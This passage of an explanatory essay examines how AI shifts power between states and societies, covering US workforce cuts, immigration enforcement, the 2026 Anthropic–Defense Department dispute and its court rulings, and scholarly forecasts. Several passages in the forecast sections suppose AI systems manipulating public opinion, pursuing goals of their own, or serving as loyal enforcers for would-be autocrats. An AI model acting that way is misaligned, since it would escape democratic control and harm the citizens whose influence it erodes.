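In Mann's terms, infrastructural power has moved from one part of the state to another. The government can audit fewer taxpayers and will probably struggle to inspect as much food, but it can find and identify far more immigrants. It has also gained some despotic power. Officials dismissed staff before Congress had decided, shared records in ways the law forbade, and collected information on people who were only watching. Courts reversed part of this, usually after the fact.

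AI explains almost none of the loss of staff. A president who wanted a smaller government could have made the same offers in 1995, and Bill Clinton shrank the workforce by a similar number, partly through buyouts. Just the News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* compares the two reductions using broader job statistics than OPM's.

AI explains more of the growth in immigration enforcement, though still probably less than money and politics do. Without AI, ICE would still have had its larger budget, more than 12,000 new employees and 47,289 tax records. But its officers could not have identified a stranger by face within moments, and they would have had to sort through many more records by hand. Ordinary databases did most of the record linking, and much of the new tools' reach came from a president's order and a change in privacy rules.

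AI could still make politically motivated staffing cuts last. A future president might want to replace the 2,600 claims examiners who left Veterans Affairs. If software is deciding most claims by then, Congress may see no reason to pay for new examiners, even if the veterans with the most complicated injuries are still waiting for decisions.

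## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Deportation officers depend on software from Palantir, and American soldiers and intelligence analysts increasingly depend on AI models from a few private companies. In 2026 Anthropic, one of those companies, refused to let the Defense Department use its models for two purposes. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal business.

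### The two excluded uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. They had no recorded security concerns about the company before the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

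Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

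In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department and now has the title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive gives a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though they may one day be critical to national defence. He objects to mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal, because he thinks the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

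### The government's measures

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

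The government then took three steps:

1. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies like the Defense Department to phase it out.
2. Shortly afterwards Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.
3. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from the department's national security systems.

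No American company had received this designation before. Other agencies complied. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude, and State Department staff wrote that they had to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

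Some officials still wanted a deal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, called Anthropic "hostile" in a memo on 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited by the district court indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

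### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Hegseth's January order required any new AI contract to allow every lawful use.

How much OpenAI gave up remains disputed. Its deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After the memo leaked, he apologised for it in an Anthropic statement. A supplier can accept "all lawful uses" and still train its model to refuse some requests, so the clause alone does not determine whether OpenAI's models would help with mass surveillance.

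### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended all three measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
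| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a future version, although it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she rejected Anthropic's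 claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

There is other evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. Before the ban, one official told Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", according to Scientific American.

The appeals court in Washington was much more willing to defer to the department. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that in September the majority found "ample support" for the designation. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what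 government users asked, and mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation.

Lin's account makes both incidents seem less serious. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because they were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei assured the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

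The courts also disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The statute in the California case defines it as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this definition could not cover a supplier that openly refuses a contract term and offers to help its customer switch. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

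On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody suspects them of bad motives. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also unresolved in October.

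As December 2026 approached, Anthropic was therefore in much the same position MeriTalk had described in April. The Defense Department could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Other agencies could still buy it, and contractors could use it for other work.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The limit on surveillance mattered because US law treats the same information differently depending on how an agency obtains it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. Police in that case had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days of one man's movements.

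But weather apps and games also record where a phone has been. Their makers can sell the records to a data broker, which can sell them to a federal agency. The Supreme Court called its ruling narrow and did not consider purchases of such records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Defense Department, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought.

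| Law | What it restricts | Why it may not stop purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches | Agencies argue that buying data on the open market is not a search |
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Phone and internet companies giving customer records to the government | It does not cover most apps and data brokers |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence | It deals mainly with intercepting or demanding data |
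| Privacy Act (1974) | Government files on individuals, including on their political activity | It has exceptions for law enforcement and intelligence |

Executive Order 12333, from 1981, also limits what intelligence agencies can collect about Americans, but a president can change it without Congress. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025, but a state law does not bind the Defense Department.

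Until recently, the cost of analysis gave most people some protection. A location record may not include a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is easy to link to its owner. If an analyst needed an hour to do this and summarise the person's week, covering 250 million adults once would take 125,000 analysts a full year. If an AI model could do the same work for 10 cents a person, it would cost $25 million, which a large agency could easily afford.

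A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this if the department's lawyers considered it lawful, whereas Anthropic's terms would have prohibited it. Lin's order describes no plan by the department to watch Americans in this way, so the dispute was about what the department might do in future. Federal immigration authorities already buy commercial data, though.

### Dependence and replacement

Forecasts that AI will hollow out the state suggest that an agency that cannot build its own models will have to accept its suppliers' terms, while forecasts that AI will strengthen the state suggest that the government will be able to compel or replace a supplier that refuses its demands.

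The government depended on Anthropic to some extent. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", the department needed six months to remove it, and officials kept negotiating after the ban. The National Security Agency reportedly started using Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of the government calling the company a security risk. Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI also did not help the department build such models itself.

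But the department never accepted Anthropic's terms, and it found another supplier within hours. The events therefore fit the second forecast better, at least while several companies sell models of similar quality. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the events do not show that it can compel a company.

The more AI suppliers a government can choose from, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse a particular use. If four companies each have a 50% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, there is about a 6% chance that all four refuse. If only one company has a good enough model, the chance of a refusal is 50%. Forethought's advice to buy AI from several independent companies would therefore also make it easier for a government to get around a refusal.

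In Mann's terms, the department kept its infrastructural power by renting it from another company. The order to contractors was an attempt at despotic power, since Congress had never authorised the secretary to forbid them from doing unrelated business with a company. Lin blocked the order, and the ruling in Washington concerned the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain.

### Whether a company should set the limits

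The government's supporters appeal to democracy, arguing that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or restrict important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

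Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He gave the example of an officer facing a swarm of drones at three in the morning, who could hardly wait for an executive to answer the phone. Anthropic says it has never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its limits concern broad areas of use.

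Anthropic's defenders reply that a company can decline to sell something without governing anyone, and that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The think tank where Samuel Hammond works and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Former CIA director Leon Panetta later supported the company's request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

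The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Amodei accepts that the department can choose a supplier that shares its views, and Lin (2026) left it free to switch to one. The government's democratic argument is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to stop a firm that makes truck parts for the army from using Claude for its accounts. A bill before Congress in July 2026 would have barred the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

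Probably nothing else would have reliably prevented mass surveillance with purchased data. None of the rulings decided whether such surveillance is lawful, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave that question open. People who suspect that an agency is watching them may also struggle to get a court to hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. An AI model might refuse to help, but the department could choose one that would comply.

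The department's own policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the secretary can change that policy, and Congress has not enacted a general ban.

A law requiring a warrant for purchased data would be a stronger check than a supplier's terms, because it would apply whichever model an agency used. It would also answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei. Without such a law, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a surveillance programme, but the department could still run it with another company's model.

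## Which way AI would push a society out of the corridor

The Defense Department found a replacement for Anthropic within hours, but the IRS has not found replacements for the auditors it lost. A government can gain power in one office and lose it in another, so single cases cannot show which way AI pushes a whole society. Writers who have attempted a general answer disagree mainly about the cause. Some focus on who adopts AI first, some on how frightened governments behave, and some on whether a state still needs its people. Others doubt that AI will push liberal democracies out of the corridor at all.

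### Who adopts AI faster

Bullock and colleagues give the simplest answer. Staying in the corridor depends on the relative power of state and society, and AI adds to the power of whoever uses it. They conclude that if AGI spreads faster among individuals and civil society groups than in government, the state could lose capacity and legitimacy, and the country could slide towards an absent Leviathan.

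The three authors think a government with AGI could slide into authoritarianism if nobody carefully constrains it. A government could therefore adopt AI quickly and still stay in the corridor, as long as courts, legislatures and privacy protections kept up.

Some historical evidence supports their argument. They cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power against their rulers. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

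Speed is hard to measure, though. Bullock and colleagues list it among the factors that nobody can foresee, and they don't propose a way to measure it. They do warn against confusing a model's capabilities with its deployment, or its deployment with its economic impact. Suppose a tax office gives all 1,000 of its staff a chatbot in January, and by December 300 of them use it every week and the office completes 2% more audits. The office adopted AI faster than almost any private firm if we count accounts, but it has barely started if we count audits.

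Agencies within the same government also adopt AI at different speeds. US immigration officers were scanning faces with their phones while the IRS was losing the people who worked on its AI.

A more useful measure would compare how much each side of a particular contest gets done, such as lawsuits filed and lawsuits decided. By that measure, US federal courts have so far kept up with the surge in people suing without a lawyer.

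Even if AI spreads faster outside government, it may not help individuals much. Wide access to AI helps them most when one competent effort is enough. A tenant who needs a clear letter to get a deposit back can write it with a free chatbot, and the landlord gains little from having a better one. But money still matters when the result depends on outdoing an opponent. If a homeowner spends $20 on AI to fight a building project and the developer spends $20,000, both get far more for their money than they would from lawyers, but the developer buys a thousand times as much.

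In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi expect established companies to use AI to protect their position. They also think power would be less centralised if small, cheap models could do much of the work of large ones.

If power moved from agencies to large firms, society would not necessarily become stronger in Acemoglu's sense, because he defines society's power by its ability to organise and take part in politics. If a few companies became too strong for regulators and customers, the state would be weaker and ordinary people would be no better able to challenge anyone. The rule about relative speed does not cover this case, because it treats everyone outside government as one side.

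It also explains little about how a fast government uses its lead. Estonia and China both began connecting their official records early, but Estonia shows people which institutions have looked at their data, while China uses its systems to find protesters. Their political institutions explain that difference better than their speed does.

### A weak government that cracks down

Samuel Hammond's 2023 essays contain the parts of a different argument, in which hollowing out is a stage on the way to despotism. He does not present it as a single chain, but the steps fit together:

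1. AI lets a very small number of people do great harm.
2. Nobody can identify all of them in advance, so precautions have to cover everyone.
3. Liberal governments adopt AI slowly and become weaker relative to the rest of society.
4. Governments that realise AI endangers their own authority are then "tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

In the first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he borrows the second step of his argument from the writer Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", which holds that a small minority that cannot compromise ends up setting the rule for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans are allergic to peanuts, but many shared spaces ban peanuts. At a rate of 2%, a school with 300 pupils is almost certain to have at least one allergic child, so its rule has to suit that child.

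On security, Hammond looks back to 2001, when nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a plane. In his account, the United States has since expanded the security measures it introduced that year and used them against domestic threats as well. Officials can therefore keep powers they acquired in a panic after it has passed, and use them against other targets.

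As Hammond acknowledges, how much harm a few people can do depends on the balance between attack and defence. If one person in a million would use AI to attempt a mass killing, a country of 300 million has 300 such people. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the country can expect three mass killings a year, and its voters would probably accept almost any security measure. If better defences reduce that chance to 0.01%, the expected rate falls to about one every 33 years.

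Good defences might also make security less visible. Hammond imagines an airport where nobody has to take off their shoes, because the airport uses a camera to compare each face with a list of known criminals and checks people's expressions, body language and social media posts for warning signs. Travellers would find this much more convenient, but the state would know far more about them.

The comparison with peanuts is imperfect because the majority has much more reason to resist constant surveillance. Going without peanuts at school is a small inconvenience to the other children, whereas constant surveillance would be a heavy burden on everyone. Governments can also restrict dangerous tools instead of watching everybody. Bullock and colleagues suggest limiting access to some AI capabilities, similar to the controls on dangerous biotechnology.

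*The technology of liberalism* describes how fear of new technology leads to calls for centralisation, from Robert Oppenheimer's support for world government after the atomic bomb to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that preventing a catastrophe might require comprehensive surveillance. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, because countries put tight controls on uranium and plutonium instead of forming a world government. But those materials are much harder to copy than an AI model that anyone can download.

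A hollowed-out government may also be unable to crack down. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes how China's leaders studied the Arab Spring revolts and then invested more in internet surveillance to prevent a revolt at home. But China had a strong state when it did this, and so did the United States in 2001. A government that can't collect taxes or keep its inspectors would have trouble paying for surveillance of the whole population.

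There are two ways around this difficulty. One is for a government to let its civilian agencies decline while it protects its police. The US government has done something similar since 2025, losing tax auditors while expanding immigration enforcement, though no AI attack prompted the change. The other is for the government's rivals to take over and rule despotically. Hammond gives the example of Afghanistan, where the state's weakness created an opening for the Taliban to provide order, together with harsh religious rules.

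Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who study the law and philosophy of AI, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In *Liberalism Forever* they suggest that if ordinary citizens could get powerful weapons, leaders would have more reason to fear those citizens and therefore to share wealth with them. They build on a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which the rich promise to pay higher taxes when a revolution threatens. The poor don't believe the promise, because the rich could break it once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take away.

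Concessions work for a broad movement that wants a larger share of the country's wealth. They would not have stopped the 19 hijackers of September 11, who had other aims. Frightened voters might even demand more surveillance themselves. Whether dangerous AI leads to concessions or to a crackdown therefore depends partly on whether leaders fear millions of people or a few dozen.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

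A government could also become despotic without an attack, a coup or new surveillance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that states serve people for two reasons. People can vote, protest and sue, and states depend on them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials and judges. Even a dictator has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to work.

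AI could gradually replace people in all these roles. The state would then lose little by ignoring the people, even if it still held elections. On the corridor diagram, society's power would fall while the state's stayed the same, and the country would leave the corridor on the despotic side.

AI could reduce the tax revenue a government loses when it represses its citizens. Suppose a government wants to close universities that produce too many dissidents, and closing them would eventually make workers 10% less productive. If 80% of its revenue comes from wage taxes, it would lose about 8% of its revenue. If AI has taken over most work and only 5% comes from wage taxes, it would lose about 0.5%, which might be less than it spends on policing student protests.

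Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy within two generations. The reverse case is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. It can do without its citizens' taxes and use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

People might not notice the change for a long time, because the early stages could be pleasant. Crime and petty corruption might fall while public services improved. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

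The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income so that nobody would starve, but it would gain power over the people who depended on that income, because they could not strike as workers can. A country could limit AI to protect its citizens' influence, but it might fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would mostly delay the process, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

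The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar forecasts, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison with oil states is wrong. The original theory of the rentier state applied to countries whose income came from abroad and could be collected by only a few people. AI profits would come largely from the domestic economy, and if the owners of the AI refused to pay their taxes or stopped production, the government would lose revenue as it does in a strike. They add that Norway has a huge oil industry and its government is still accountable to voters.

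They accept that much depends on who owns the AI, and criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about ownership. They distinguish four possibilities. The table's last column applies their point about withholding revenue to each.

| Who owns the AI | Who could withhold revenue from the state |
|---|---|
| The government owns one dominant system | Almost nobody |
| A handful of companies compete | Their owners and managers |
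| Many people own cheap models that are nearly as good as the best | A large part of the population |
| AI agents own themselves and sell their work | The agents |

Only broad ownership gives ordinary people much leverage of this kind, and even then that leverage may be weaker than a strike. A bus driver can stop a bus by staying at home, but a pensioner with a few shares in an AI company can't stop its computers, and selling the shares would just pass them to somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

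Norway was a democracy before it discovered its oil, so its example shows that good institutions can survive a new source of wealth that needs few workers. But it doesn't show what would happen if AI also replaced the police officers and clerks who carry out an elected government's decisions.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work would lose its value. Suppose an AI could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in one minute, but that minute of computing time would earn $40 in drug research. A bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour is still cheaper. If companies then build so many computers that the minute is worth only four cents, the bookkeeper can't compete. Wages could therefore hold up for some time after AI becomes better at every job, and the state would still need its taxpayers during that time.

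### Markets and elections that survive

Goldstein and Salib think that pessimists underestimate markets and democracy. They still expect both to need major reforms, and they do not claim that either will survive whatever people do. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, but wrongly concluded that it was heading for collapse. Democracies built welfare states instead, and the United States broke up Standard Oil.

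Goldstein and Salib's best argument about government comes from selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend on supporters. A dictator who needs 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $100 million. A prime minister who needs 50 million voters could give each of them only $2,000, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads, schools and clean water that everyone can use. This argument doesn't depend on voters having jobs. If one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think, politicians could easily win votes by taxing or even expropriating it.

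The argument depends on the leader needing human supporters, a problem Goldstein and Salib have discussed. Forethought's summary of an interview with them includes the possibility that loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers would remove a ruler's need for a human winning coalition and so make autocracy more competitive. The dictator could then keep the $100 million that would otherwise go to each coalition member. A prime minister who lost an election might also refuse to leave if the police who enforce the result were machines that took the prime minister's orders.

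The paper answers that AI agents might have goals of their own and bargain with rulers, as people do now. That would limit rulers' power, but the agents might bargain for more electricity and computers instead of better schools.

Elections would also need protection from AI voters. If every AI had a vote and a copy cost $100 to create and run, a billionaire could buy ten million loyal votes for $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI that merely serves a particular person, or capping the share of votes that AI can cast.

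A commenter on *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* is more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligent AI could manipulate public opinion and people's decisions well enough to achieve any political outcome, and take anyone's property, without breaking a law. This is a serious possibility if one system is far ahead of the rest. If several rival systems were about equally persuasive, they might partly cancel one another out, much as political advertisers do now.

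### Office politics that AI cannot remove

Farrell and Shalizi think that both hopes and fears about AI government rest on a misunderstanding of bureaucracy, and they criticise Bullock, Hammond and Krier's paper by name. In their view, bureaucracies are frustrating mainly because they have to pursue conflicting goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A more intelligent planner could have calculated how many tanks a given amount of steel would make, but not how many refrigerators a tank was worth. Somebody had to decide that, and people at every level kept arguing about it.

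They expect officials to keep playing politics when AI arrives. China's central government has judged provincial officials partly by economic statistics, so the officials learned to manipulate the statistics. If Beijing switched to AI-written reports, a mayor could tell subordinates to put good news in the internal documents the AI reads. An AI that explains a leader's wishes might also change its answer depending on how a question is worded, and an experienced official would soon learn which wording produced the most convenient answer.

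AI summaries also lose information, particularly about unusual cases. A human official who handles a case the rules don't cover may learn something about the rules, while an algorithm may misclassify it with high confidence. Farrell and Shalizi offer a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy using language models will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope.

Some of their technical doubts already look dated. They cite research suggesting that language models become less coherent the longer they reason, but AI models have since made major mathematical discoveries. But their point about conflicting goals does not depend on how capable the models are, and it is a good reason to doubt that any AI could run a government without politics.

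It is a weaker reason to expect freedom to survive. A despot can rule with the wrong answer about tanks and refrigerators, as long as everyone obeys it. A badly informed state can also do enormous harm. Farrell and Shalizi themselves give the example of Maoist China, where local officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took crops based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

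AI can also hollow out an agency it can't replace, if the people in charge believe it can. Shortly after Trump's re-election, one of the two authors asked someone close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person said it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

### Signs that would distinguish the forecasts

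Several of the forecasts predict the same events. All of them are compatible with more AI in government, for example, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to redistribute AI profits, as do their critics. So the most useful signs are those on which the forecasts differ.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The faster adopter wins | Backlogs and evasion grow mainly at agencies that adopt AI late | Early and late adopters do about equally well |
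| Weakness leads to a crackdown | A weakened government gets emergency powers after an AI attack and keeps them | The powers expire, or cover only dangerous tools |
| The state stops needing people | Schools, health care and rights decline as wage taxes become less important, although elections continue | Countries that rely little on wage taxes keep serving their citizens |
| Markets and elections hold | Voters replace governments, and the new ones change how AI is taxed and used | Elections no longer change policy, or losers stay in office |
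| Office politics survives | Officials still bend AI reports and reinterpret orders | One instruction changes thousands of decisions at once |

The order of events matters for the crackdown forecast. If a government expands surveillance while its tax and inspection agencies are still strong, hollowing out did not cause it. A law that gives the police access to everyone's AI conversations for two years after an attack would be a clear test, because anyone could check in the third year whether the access had ended.

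Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity is the least useful of these, because American rules had become too long for most people to read years before AI could write them. Even longer rules would not show that AI was taking control.

Whether democracy still works is a better indicator, but checking it requires tracking particular promises. Suppose voters elect a party that promises to double the tax on AI profits. If the law passes and the companies pay, Goldstein and Salib's confidence looks justified. If ministers drop the plan because their AI advisers recommend against it and the state can manage without the voters' cooperation, Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case. One broken promise would prove little, since human lobbyists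 have defeated plenty of taxes without AI. The same result in several countries over several elections would be much harder to explain by human lobbying.
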